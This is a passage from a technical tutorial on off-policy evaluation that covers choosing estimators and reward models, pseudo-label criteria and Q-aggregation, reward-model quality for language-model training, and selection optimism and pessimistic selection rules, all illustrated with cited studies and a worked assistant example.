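### Testing estimators on a policy that has already run

A developer with logs from several policies can test the estimators on a policy whose value is known. *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation* treats one of the logged policies as the candidate. The average reward in that policy's own log gives its value, and each estimator predicts this value from the other policies' logs. Repeating this with resampled rows and different settings shows both the average error and how large the errors can get. On the coupon platform, which had logs from three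 policies, self-normalized IPS was the most accurate when the reward was whether users consumed content. Clipped IPS had a mean squared error 29 times as high.

This is the most direct evidence available if the new candidate resembles one of the past policies, but the ranking may not carry over to a candidate that behaves differently. In *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Udagawa, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022) found in simulations that the approach often led to a poor choice of estimator when the candidate differed greatly from the logging policies.

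Betlei suggests a narrower use of past tests, in which a developer finds the number of codes that best reproduces the result of an earlier A/B test and keeps that number for later candidates. In the simulation, this gave the same choice as calibrating separately for each candidate in 65 of 80 cases. Spending the same budget on uniformly random recommendations worked worse than SLOPE, because few of the random items were ones the candidate would often recommend.

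### Constructing a similar problem with PAS-IF

PAS-IF, the method of Udagawa and colleagues, creates a stand-in for the candidate from the log itself. A neural network assigns each row a probability $\rho(x,a)$ of going into a pseudo-candidate's log, and the remaining rows form a pseudo-logging policy's log. The two parts then look as if they came from the policies

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid x) \propto \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\rho(x,a), \qquad \tilde\pi_0(a\mid x) \propto \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\big(1-\rho(x,a)\big).$$

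Training makes the ratio of these two policies as close as possible to the real importance weights, while assigning about 20% of the rows to the pseudo-candidate. The average reward in that 20% is the known answer, which each estimator predicts from the other 80%.

The aim is to test the estimators on a problem about as hard as the real one, but the log limits how similar the test problem can be. Way 3 makes up 5% of the assistant's log, so it can make up at most 25% of a part that contains 20% of the rows, whereas candidate B uses it 80% of the time. The pseudo-candidate is therefore always much closer to the logging policy than B is.

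On data from a coupon experiment with 40,985 users, PAS-IF chose better estimators on average than the method that reuses a past policy. The improvement was clear for two of the three policies tested and small for the third. The estimators it chose still had 1.7 to 2.9 times the mean squared error of the best available. In the UCI tests, PAS-IF favored the direct method even where that method performed poorly, and Cief and colleagues suspect that bias in PAS-IF's tuning procedure causes this. PAS-IF is best suited to comparing different types of estimator when the candidate differs moderately from the logging policy and no past policy resembles it. The developer can first tune each estimator with SLOPE, as Udagawa and colleagues did.

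### Learning from simulated tasks with AutoOPE

In *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning*, Felicioni, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2024) generated 250,000 synthetic evaluation tasks, in which the true values are known, and trained a random forest to predict each estimator's mean squared error. The forest's 43 inputs include the number of rows in the log, the variance of the rewards, several measures of distance between the two policies, and properties of the estimator. For a new log, the developer computes these inputs and chooses the estimator with the lowest predicted error.

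On the ZOZOTOWN data, the estimator AutoOPE chose had 1.8 times the error of the best one, compared with 5.5 times for PAS-IF's choice. AutoOPE also made the better choice in 37 of 40 tests on UCI data and was about ten times as fast. These tests compared AutoOPE only with PAS-IF, so they don't show whether AutoOPE is better than cross-validation.

AutoOPE doesn't need a held-out estimate of the candidate's value, which makes it attractive when the validator would be too noisy. But its performance is limited by how closely the synthetic tasks match the real one. The paper's error bound grows with the distance between them, and a developer can't measure that distance. If a past A/B test is available, it's worth checking whether AutoOPE would have chosen a good estimator for it.

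### Using the chosen estimator

Udagawa and colleagues recommend choosing a separate estimator for each candidate policy, which led to better choices among 20 policies in their simulations. But using different estimators can distort a close comparison. If we estimate A's value by the direct method with the crude model and B's by IPS, the expected difference between the estimates is $0.652 - 0.60 = 0.052$, while the true difference is 0.030. Chance errors in the same rows also no longer cancel. For two close candidates, using one estimator for both is safer, chosen by how well it does on each.

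The developer may be able to combine several estimators instead of picking one. *OPERA* (2024) uses the bootstrap to weight them and returns a single combined score. The developer should choose or weight the estimators using only the rows outside the test part, because the usual standard error is calculated as if the estimator were fixed in advance. If the developer tries several estimators on the test part and reports the most convenient score, that score is no longer an independent check.

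## Ranking reward models when some or all of them are wrong

Developers can judge an estimator by comparing one number with another, but a reward model makes a separate prediction for every context and action. To choose among reward models, they need a score that summarizes many errors, most of which nobody can observe.

The simplest case is the difference between two actions, since this difference determines which of them is better. In the invented example, users approve of 64% of way-2 answers and 60% of way-1 answers, so the effect of using way 2 instead of way 1 is 0.04. In general, the effect in context $x$ is

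$$\tau(x) = q(x,2) - q(x,1),$$

and each candidate model predicts it with some function $\hat\tau(x)$. The developer wants the candidate with the smallest mean squared error, $R(\hat\tau) = \mathbb{E}[(\hat\tau(X)-\tau(X))^2]$. No row contains $\tau(x)$, because no user rated both answers.

### A noisy label for every row

Counterfactual cross-validation, the method of Saito and Yasui, replaces the missing effect with a doubly robust pseudo-label:

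$$\tilde\tau_i = f(x_i,2) - f(x_i,1) + s_i\,\frac{r_i - f(x_i,a_i)}{p_i}.$$

Here $f$ is a reward model that the developer fits only to build the labels, and $s_i$ is $+1$ for a way-2 row and $-1$ for a way-1 row. (The paper has only two actions; with three, a way-3 row gets $s_i = 0$.) This is the doubly robust estimator applied to the difference between two actions on a single row.

If $f$ predicts 0.60 for everything, a way-2 answer gets the label $0.40/0.15 = 2.67$ if approved and $-4.00$ if disapproved. A way-1 answer gets $-0.50$ if approved and $0.75$ if disapproved, and every way-3 row gets 0. The expected average of these labels is exactly 0.04, even though the nonzero labels are all far from it.

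Each candidate's score is its mean squared distance from the labels:

$$\hat R(\hat\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\tilde\tau_i - \hat\tau(x_i)\big)^2.$$

If the label is unbiased in every context, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(\hat\tau)\big] = R(\hat\tau) + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde\tau-\tau)^2\big].$$

The last term does not depend on the candidate, so the difference between two candidates' expected scores equals the difference between their true errors. This holds even if every candidate is wrong. Suppose one model always predicts 0 and another always predicts 0.10. Both are wrong, with true errors of 0.0016 and 0.0036. Their expected scores are 1.8467 and 1.8487. These are far too large to be useful estimates of the errors, but they differ by 0.0020, just as the true errors do.

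### The noise in the ranking

With a finite log, the score contains one more term that depends on the candidate:

$$W = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\hat\tau(x_i)-\tau(x_i)\big)\big(\tilde\tau_i-\tau(x_i)\big).$$

Its expected value is zero, but in any particular log it can put the candidates in the wrong order. Saito and Yasui prove that

$$\operatorname{Var}(W) \le \frac{4\,C_{\max}}{n}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\tilde\tau\mid X)\big],$$

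where $C_{\max}$ is the candidate's largest squared error in any context. The developer cannot change $C_{\max}$ but can reduce the variance of the labels by choosing a better $f$.

With two actions, if $e(x)$ is the probability of way 2 and $\delta_a$ is the error of $f$ for way $a$, a poor $f$ adds this much to the label's variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1-e}{e}}\;\delta_2 + \sqrt{\tfrac{e}{1-e}}\;\delta_1\right)^2\right].$$

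If way 2 made up 15% of the log, errors about way 2 would be multiplied by 2.38 and errors about way 1 by 0.42. An ordinary fit gives more weight to errors about way 1, because most of its rows come from way 1.

The developer cannot compute this expression, because it depends on the true mean rewards. Saito and Yasui therefore minimize an upper bound on it. They train a neural network that first turns the context into a representation $\Phi(x)$ and then predicts the reward $h(\Phi(x),a)$, using the loss

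$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \omega_i\,\big(r_i - h(\Phi(x_i),a_i)\big)^2 + \alpha\, D .$$

The weight $\omega_i$ is proportional to the squared multiplier for the row's action divided by that action's share of the log. $D$ is the distance between the representations of way-1 and way-2 rows. Penalizing $D$ encourages the network to represent the two groups similarly, so that what it learns about way 2 also applies to contexts where the system used way 1. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

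The table shows how much $f$ matters in the example for the candidates that predict 0 and 0.10. Because both predictions are constant, the one closer to the average label gets the better score, so the worse model ranks first if that average exceeds 0.05.

| Model $f$ used for the labels | Variance of a label | Chance of picking the worse model, 2,000 rounds | 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything (an IPS label) | 5.02 | 42% | 26% |
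| 0.60 for everything | 1.85 | 37% | 15% |
| Perfect | 1.84 | 37% | 15% |

Using any reasonable $f$ gives almost all of the improvement. The special loss could matter more where approval varies a lot between contexts. With 2,000 rounds, even perfect labels do only moderately better than a coin toss.

The method lowers a bound on the noise but gives no confidence interval for the ranking, and the bound can't supply one because $C_{\max}$ depends on the unknown effect. A developer can instead compute a paired standard error for the difference between two candidates' squared distances, as when comparing two policies. In the example with $f$ at 0.60 and 2,000 rounds, the standard error is about 0.09 for each score and 0.006 for the paired difference. The latter is still three times the true gap of 0.002, so the developer would know that the log can't reliably rank the two candidates.

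### Fitting the labels on the rows they score

The variance bound assumes that the rows' labels are independent, and the proof that each label is unbiased treats $f$ as fixed. But the published algorithm trains $f$ on the validation set and then computes labels for the same rows, so each label depends on every reward in the set. An error in $f$ can therefore shift many labels together, and the noise may not shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

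The label can also become biased, as the doubly robust score did when its reward model memorized the rows. Suppose $f$ memorizes each row's reward and predicts 0.60 for the other actions. A way-2 row then gets the label $r_i - 0.60$, which averages 0.04, and rows from ways 1 and 3 get labels that average 0. The overall average is $0.15 \times 0.04 = 0.006$, so a candidate that predicts no effect would beat the one that correctly predicts 0.04.

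How much this matters depends on how flexible $f$ is. *Causal Q-Aggregation for CATE Model Selection* (Lan and Syrgkanis, 2023) analyzes a related method and proves a guarantee that allows the same rows to be used twice. (CATE, the conditional average treatment effect, is the $\tau(x)$ above.) The error bound gains one term that grows with the complexity of the family containing $f$ and another that depends on the fourth power of the errors in the labels. Cross-fitting avoids the problem caused by reusing rows.

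### The test on 747 children

Saito and Yasui tested the method on data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomized study of early support for children's cognitive development. The dataset has 747 children and 25 features. Its outcomes are simulated, so the true effects are known. The dataset's creator removed a biased subset of the treated children to imitate a log without random assignment. Saito and Yasui combined five machine-learning algorithms with five ways of estimating effects to get 25 candidates. In each of 100 realizations of the data, they ranked the candidates by each criterion on a validation set of about 260 children.

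The plug-in criterion uses $f(x,2)-f(x,1)$ as the label, without the correction. The $\tau$-risk criterion measures how well the predicted effect explains each outcome's deviation from its average. Regret is how much the chosen model's error exceeds the best candidate's, as a fraction of the best candidate's error.

| Criterion | Rank correlation with the truth | Worst case | Regret | Worst case |
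|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual cross-validation | 0.921 ± 0.005 | 0.666 | 0.066 ± 0.012 | 0.562 |
| Plug-in | 0.914 ± 0.006 | 0.591 | 0.073 ± 0.012 | 0.780 |
| $\tau$-risk | 0.312 ± 0.030 | −0.553 | 1.392 ± 0.130 | 7.884 |
| IPS label | 0.195 ± 0.039 | −0.749 | 1.032 ± 0.100 | 6.779 |

The advantage over $\tau$-risk and the IPS label is large. The advantage over the plug-in criterion is 0.007 in rank correlation, with a standard error of about 0.008 if the two results were independent. For average regret, the difference is also 0.007, with a standard error of about 0.017. Both criteria ran on the same realizations, so a paired standard error might be smaller, but the paper doesn't report one. Worst-case regret appears to improve more, but each figure comes from a single realization out of 100. When the criteria were used to tune the settings of one model, the average errors were 0.256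 and 0.257.

The test is therefore good evidence against very noisy labels but weak evidence for the doubly robust correction. One possible reason for the weak evidence is that the network, which had three hidden layers of 100 units, was trained on the same roughly 260 children in the validation set whose labels it then supplied. This would shrink the residuals and make the corrected label resemble the plug-in label.

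### What a biased label does

Suppose the expected label in context $x$ is $\tau(x) + b(x)$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(\hat\tau)\big] = R(\hat\tau) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(X)\big(\tau(X)-\hat\tau(X)\big)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The middle term depends on the candidate, so the ranking can now be wrong no matter how long the log is. The score in effect measures each candidate's distance to $\tau + b$, so models that share the label's bias rank highest.

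In the example, the true effect is 0.04. With a label bias of 0.03, a model that predicts 0.07 has a true error of $0.03^2 = 0.0009$, but its middle term is $2 \times 0.03 \times (-0.03) = -0.0018$. Its total is $-0.0009$, so it ranks ahead of the correct model, which gets 0. More data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong model. The same algebra explains why the direct method kept being selected in the earlier experiment when it was also the validator.

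The bias affects the comparison of two candidate models only through $2\,\mathbb{E}[b(X)(\hat\tau_1(X)-\hat\tau_2(X))]$. A bias that is the same in every context therefore distorts the comparison when the models predict different average effects, but not when they disagree only about which users benefit.

For the doubly robust label, the bias in the part that concerns action $a$ is a product of two errors:

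$$\left(1-\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\hat p(a\mid x)}\right)\big(f(x,a)-q(x,a)\big),$$

where $\hat p$ is the propensity in the log and $\pi_0$ the real one. Suppose the log records 0.10 for way 2 when the assistant really used it 15% of the time, and $f$ predicts 0.58 when the true approval rate is 0.64. The product is $(-0.5)\times(-0.06) = 0.03$, the bias in the example. With a plug-in label, every error in $f$ goes straight into the label, even when the propensities are right.

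Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, call the resulting bias toward candidates that resemble the criterion's own model congeniality bias. They simulated outcomes for a set of real patient features and used each criterion to select among ten candidates, each combining one of five estimation strategies with either linear regression or boosted trees. To avoid counting correct selections as bias, they examined what each criterion selected when it missed the best candidate. Plug-in criteria often selected candidates built with their own strategy, and pseudo-label criteria did so less. Bias toward the same underlying algorithm was more widespread. Criteria that used boosted trees tended to select candidates that also used them, even when the criteria were based on pseudo-labels.

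A developer can check for this problem by building the labels from two very different models, such as a linear regression and boosted trees, and comparing the rankings. If the top candidate changes with the labels, the score reflects the choice of $f$ as well as the quality of the candidates. Agreement between the rankings is less informative, because a wrong propensity or an unrecorded variable that affects both the action and the reward could bias both sets of labels in the same way.

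### Scoring the predicted reward of each action

With many actions, it can be easier to score a reward model's prediction for one action at a time. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, study this for medical risk models, for example to find out how well a model would predict heart disease if nobody took statins. Written for a log, their doubly robust estimate of the squared error for action $a$ is

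$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat h_a(x_i) + \frac{\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]}{p_i}\Big\{\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a)\big)^2-\hat h_a(x_i)\Big\}\right].$$

The function $\hat h_a$ is a separate model that predicts the squared error in each context. The estimate is consistent if either $\hat h_a$ or the propensities are right, even if the reward model $\hat q$ is misspecified. The reward model may also use fewer features than the logging policy. A developer could therefore evaluate a simple reward model that uses only the length and language of a prompt, even if the logging policy also used the user's history.

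However, a model that predicts rewards well may predict the differences between them badly. Suppose the true rewards are 0.60 for way 1 and 0.64 for way 2. A model that predicts 0.62 for both is off by only 0.02 each time, but it predicts no difference between them. A model that predicts 0.65 and 0.69 is off by 0.05 each time, but it gets the difference exactly right. The second model is therefore better for choosing between the two ways, despite its larger errors.

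This happened in the simulations of Curth and van der Schaar. Among models that predict both outcomes, selecting by ordinary held-out error found better outcome predictors but worse effect predictors than selecting by pseudo-labels. Reweighting the held-out errors by the inverse propensity made no difference, so the cause was the choice of target rather than the mix of rows.

### When a smaller error leads to a worse decision

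A developer who only wants to choose the better action needs the sign of the effect, and even a model that predicts the effect more accurately can get the sign wrong. Suppose the true effect of way 2 over way 1 is $+0.01$ in every context. A model that predicts $-0.01$ always picks the wrong action, with a squared error of 0.0004. A model that predicts $+0.10$ always picks the right action, although its squared error is 0.0081, about 20 times as large.

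The mistake here reduces reward by only 0.01 per interaction. In general, getting the sign of $\tau(x)$ wrong loses $|\tau(x)|$, which is never more than the model's error $|\hat\tau(x)-\tau(x)|$. The average loss from bad choices is therefore at most the square root of the mean squared error. A model with a tiny mean squared error can't lead to very bad decisions on average, but of two imperfect models, the one with the smaller error may still lead to worse choices.

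Which model is better can also depend on the cost of the actions. If a way-2 answer cost the equivalent of 0.05 in approval, way 1 would be the better choice. The model that predicts $-0.01$ would then lead to the right choice, and the one that predicts $+0.10$ would lead to way 2, losing 0.04 on every interaction.

One remedy is to turn each model into a policy that picks the action with the highest predicted reward, then estimate that policy's value. This measures what matters for deployment, but it can discard a lot of information. A model that predicts an effect of 0.02 in every context gives the same policy as one that predicts 0.50. When two models' policies differ in 3% of contexts, only the few rows from those contexts affect the difference in their estimated values. Curth and van der Schaar left policy-value criteria out of their study partly because an earlier comparison had found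 that selecting by these criteria led to worse models, even when the models were judged by policy value.

A reasonable compromise is to use pseudo-label error to remove clearly poor models, then compare the policies that the remaining models produce. If a reward model will only supply predictions to a doubly robust estimator, its errors affect decisions less directly, through the estimator's variance.

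### Later comparisons of the criteria

*Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation* (Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger test, with 34 criteria, 415 candidate models and 78 datasets. Seventy-five of the datasets came from a 2016 competition, and the other three from generative models fitted to data on job training and twin births. The table gives the extra error of the chosen model as a fraction of the best candidate's error, averaged over 20 random seeds.

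| Criterion | Competition data | Job training (CPS) | Job training (PSID) | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust label, a separate model for each action | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Plug-in label, a separate model for each action | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Doubly robust label, one model for both actions | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Plug-in label, one model for both actions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
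| IPS label | 3.21 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Doubly robust policy value | 13.02 | 2.33 | 0.46 | 1.61 |

As in the IHDP test, the correction adds almost nothing to a plug-in label that uses the same $f$, and the choice of $f$ matters far more. Mahajan and colleagues used automated search to tune $f$, and they suggest that plug-in criteria did poorly in earlier studies because the models behind them were badly tuned.

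Their results differ from those of Curth and van der Schaar, who found that pseudo-label criteria did best overall and that plug-in criteria were the most likely to do badly. The results also conflict for a criterion based on the same idea as $\tau$-risk, which was often closest to the ideal choice in the smaller study but chose models with five times the best candidate's error on the competition data. No criterion has done best in every setting, so a published ranking is a poor guide to which one will work best on a new log.

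All of these studies estimated the propensities from data. When a system records its own propensities, its cross-fitted doubly robust labels are unbiased even if $f$ is poor. The case for using these labels on AI logs is therefore stronger than the benchmark results alone would indicate.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried selecting in two stages, first choosing the best model within each family by a criterion suited to that family, then comparing the winners. Two-stage selection did better in about 29% of the combinations of dataset and criterion and never significantly worse. For the doubly robust policy value, it reduced the extra error on the competition data from 13.02 to 0.64, probably because the first stage had already removed the worst models.

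### Combining the candidates

If two models err in opposite directions, a blend can be more accurate than either. A weight of 0.6 on the model that predicts 0 and 0.4 on the model that predicts 0.10 produces the correct effect of 0.04.

Stacking chooses the weights that minimize the blend's squared distance from the labels. With many candidates it can fit the noise in the labels, and Lan and Syrgkanis propose a variant called Q-aggregation. It chooses nonnegative weights $\theta_j$ that add up to 1 and minimize

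$$(1-\nu)\,\hat R\Big(\sum_j \theta_j\hat\tau_j\Big) + \nu\sum_j \theta_j\,\hat R(\hat\tau_j).$$

The term multiplied by $\nu$ penalizes weight on models that score badly on their own. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives ordinary stacking, and $\nu = 1$ picks the best-scoring model. With $\nu = 1/2$ and labels that average 0.04, Q-aggregation gives the two models weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The blend predicts 0.03, with a squared error of 0.0001.

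For $M$ candidates and $n$ validation rows, Lan and Syrgkanis prove that the blend's error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most a term of order $\log(M)/n$, plus the squared label bias. This holds even if no candidate is close to the truth. If we instead pick the single best-scoring model, the excess error can be of order $\sqrt{\log(M)/n}$ in the worst case. For 25 candidates and 2,000 rows, the two rates are 0.0016 for blending and 0.040 for picking, ignoring constant factors. The difference between the two methods is largest when several models are about equally good.

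The experiments used eight candidates and doubly robust labels, with $\nu = 0.1$. The table shows the excess error over the best candidate, scaled so that 1 is the average excess of all the models.

| Data | Best-scoring single model | Stacking | Q-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully simulated | 0.567 | 0.488 | 0.485 |
| Real features, simple simulated outcomes | 0.234 | 0.204 | 0.194 |
| Real features, outcomes from a fitted forest | 0.258 | 0.322 | 0.300 |
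| All experiments | 0.353 | 0.338 | 0.327 |

Blending helped in two of the three groups. In the third, one type of model was clearly best because it matched the way the outcomes had been simulated, and mixing in others made the predictions worse. Q-aggregation improved on stacking only slightly. All three methods did better overall than always using the same type of model, which scored 0.508 at best.

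A blend takes more compute to run because every model with a positive weight must make a prediction. Lan and Syrgkanis give a greedy version that uses at most two models and has the same statistical guarantee. Blending cannot correct a biased label. With a label bias of 0.03, the weights would move the blend toward 0.07, and a larger set of candidates would make it easier to reach that value.

### Reward models that train language models

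In language-model training, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Developers want this process to produce a good language model, but they usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of held-out response pairs where it gives the higher score to the response people preferred.

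Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow, if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the language model is likely to write. Training relies on differences between those scores. If $v$ is their average variance at the start, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $v^{-1/3}$, so reducing the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound.

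They tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own responses and responses from a public dataset. A sixth, artificial one ranked everything correctly, but its scores differed only slightly. Four of the six are shown here.

| Reward model trained on | Variance of scores | Accuracy, language model's own responses | Accuracy, dataset responses |
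|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Dataset responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial, perfect ranking | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated with the variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on dataset responses at −0.51. It correlated most strongly with the average of variance and accuracy, at 0.94. Six models are very few for a correlation, and the artificial one was designed to separate accuracy from variance, so the negative correlation may not be typical.

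Accuracy still matters, especially in longer training. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest gain in reward as scored by the model used for training, but the true reward did not rise to match because that reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a practical case of low variance. A judge with 8 billion parameters was very accurate on a fixed set of examples, but during training it gave almost identical scores to all four responses in each group examined. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters separated the responses better and trained the strongest policy in the comparison. This diagnosis is based on only eight groups of responses.

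*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of judge for creative writing. One kind reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, and the other gave only its verdict. The reasoning judges had higher held-out accuracy at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But training with the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, measured by the highest rating that a 32-billion-parameter reference judge gave during training. In five of the eight, the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

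The same thing happened within one training run. According to the reference judge, a reasoning judge checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3% accuracy, so a developer who kept the most accurate checkpoint would have made the wrong choice.

That reference judge is a weak point in the evidence. It was an answer-only model from the same family as the judges, so it could share their biases, as a biased label does. The reasoning judges agreed with it more often on human-written stories, so a shared bias would have to appear mainly on stories written by the trained policies. Raychev and colleagues consider this possible but did not test it. A different judge preferred the answer-only policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference. In one setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories started with the same line,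 which few readers would consider good creative writing.

The data a developer uses to measure a reward model's accuracy also matters. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a general benchmark was negatively correlated with the improvement in the trained model, and accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted that improvement much better. This is another case of the problem with plain held-out error, because the test responses come from other models, while training depends on the responses that the current policy writes.

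That benchmark was RewardBench 2, and the paper that introduced it (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar warning. It found that the benchmark's scores were strongly correlated with results in best-of-N sampling, where a fixed language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. But performance could drop considerably in training if the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. Best-of-N is the easier case because the policy does not change in response to the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

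Benchmark scores can correlate weakly even with best-of-N results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores have rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with training results. The two older benchmarks in its comparison had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

A better offline measure may exist for judges that explain their verdicts. *R-Align* (2026) compares ordinary accuracy with a score that also requires the judge's reasons to be sound. On one benchmark, the judges' accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76% and correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while the stricter score correlated at 0.95. Some of the judges were the paper's own models, trained to give sound reasons, so the result needs confirmation on judges from other developers.

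For now, held-out accuracy is most useful for rejecting poor reward models. A developer can measure it on fresh responses from the policy about to be trained, and check that the scores vary among responses to the same prompt. The developer can then use each of the few reward models that pass to train a policy in a short run, and have people or an unrelated judge compare the policies. The runs should not be too short, because Razin and colleagues found that training with a reward model that gives the fastest early gains can later stop improving the true reward or reduce it.

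## Picking one candidate from many

Suppose a developer scores ten candidate policies on held-out rows, and all ten have the same true value. Their scores still differ because of random errors, and the highest score probably belongs to a candidate whose error raised its score. Selection optimism is the amount by which the winning score overstates the winner's true value. The table gives its average when the errors are independent and normal with equal standard errors. The last column uses candidate B's standard error of 0.064 at 2,000 rounds.

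| Equally good candidates | Selection optimism, in standard errors | With a standard error of 0.064 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.21 |

B's true gain over the logging policy is 0.043. The highest estimated gain among ten candidates as noisy as B would average more than twice that, even if none were better than the logging policy. Each score on held-out rows is unbiased, but the highest score is still biased upward. Scoring the candidates on the same rows reduces this bias because they share some of their errors. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

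Candidates with noisy scores also get picked too often. Suppose nine of the ten equally good candidates have A's standard error of 0.018 and one has B's. If the errors are independent, the noisy candidate gets the highest score about 34% of the time instead of 10%. When it does, its score is too high by about 0.07 on average.

Saito and Nomura state the problem as a two-sided inequality. If $\pi^*$ is the truly best candidate, $\hat\pi$ is the one with the highest score and the scores are unbiased, then

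$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)\big] \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The left side holds because $\hat\pi$ scores at least as high as $\pi^*$ in every log, and the score of $\pi^*$ equals its true value on average. The right side holds because no candidate has a higher true value than $\pi^*$. When a developer uses IPS to choose between A and B with 2,000 rounds, the chosen policy's score averages about 0.664, the best policy's true value is about 0.652, and the chosen policy's true value averages about 0.643.

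### A search that made the policy worse

Saito and Nomura measured the effect in a simulation with ten possible actions, 1,000 training rows and 1,000 validation rows. They used an adaptive search to try 1,000 combinations of settings, favoring those similar to earlier high scorers. For each combination, they fitted a reward model, turned its predictions into a policy, and scored it with IPS on the same validation rows. They averaged the results over 25 random seeds.

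The validation score rose in every case, but the true value depended on the logging policy. With a uniformly random logging policy, the search found a much better policy. With a moderately good one, the true value hardly changed. With a nearly optimal one, the search ended with a policy significantly worse than the logging policy it had started from. The validation score still showed a substantial improvement, so a developer would have had no warning.

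Random search produced a better policy than the adaptive method in the near-optimal case, even though it raised the validation score less. The adaptive method more often tried settings whose scores were much too high. The doubly robust estimator gave similar results.

Saito and Nomura propose two changes to the search. One is to maximize a lower confidence bound instead of the score:

$$\hat V_-(\pi) = \hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) - t_{1-\delta}\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n-1}},$$

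where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance of the weighted rewards and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's t distribution. Their default is $\delta = 0.1$.

The other change mixes every policy with the logging policy. In trial $t$ of $T$, the search evaluates

$$\pi_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\hat\pi_t + \alpha_t\,\pi_0, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha_{\text{init}} + (1-\alpha_{\text{init}})\Big(\frac{t}{T}\Big)^{\gamma}\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}s_j .$$

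Here $s_j$ is $1$ if the logging policy was significantly better than the policy in trial $j$, $-1$ if it was significantly worse, and $0$ otherwise. If the logging policy wins every comparison, $\alpha_t$ reaches 1 and the search returns the logging policy. If it loses every comparison and $\alpha_{\text{init}} = 0.5$, $\alpha_t$ falls to 0.

When the logging policy was nearly optimal, the combined method stayed close to it. In an ablation in the same setting, the lower bound accounted for a 1.6% improvement and the mixing for 23.6%. Imitating the logging policy helps most when that policy is already good, so the 23.6% probably overstates the usual benefit of mixing. When the logging policy was uniformly random, mixing only slowed the search.

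Mixing adds no evidence about a candidate, as with the earlier half-and-half mixture of B and the logging policy. It only reduces the developer's loss if the candidate is bad.

### The pessimistic rule

The pessimistic rule chooses the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest score. For a release decision, it is natural to bound the gain over the logging policy, using the paired standard error. The table shows one-sided 95% lower bounds for logs in which every event occurs at its expected frequency.

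| | Estimated gain | Lower bound, 2,000 rounds | Lower bound, 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the logging policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate A | 0.013 | −0.009 | 0.006 |
| Candidate B | 0.043 | −0.060 | 0.011 |

With 2,000 logged rounds, B has the highest score, but both candidates' lower bounds are negative, so the pessimistic rule keeps the logging policy. With 20,000 rounds, the rule chooses B. Chance can change the decision at 2,000 rounds, because A's lower bound is above zero in about a quarter of logs that size and B's is in about 15%.

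### Logarithmic smoothing

A normal lower bound is unreliable when a few rows have very large weights, and the empirical Bernstein bound is often too loose. In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) derive a tighter bound by changing the estimator. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is

$$\hat V_\lambda(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\big(1+\lambda\, w_i r_i\big).$$

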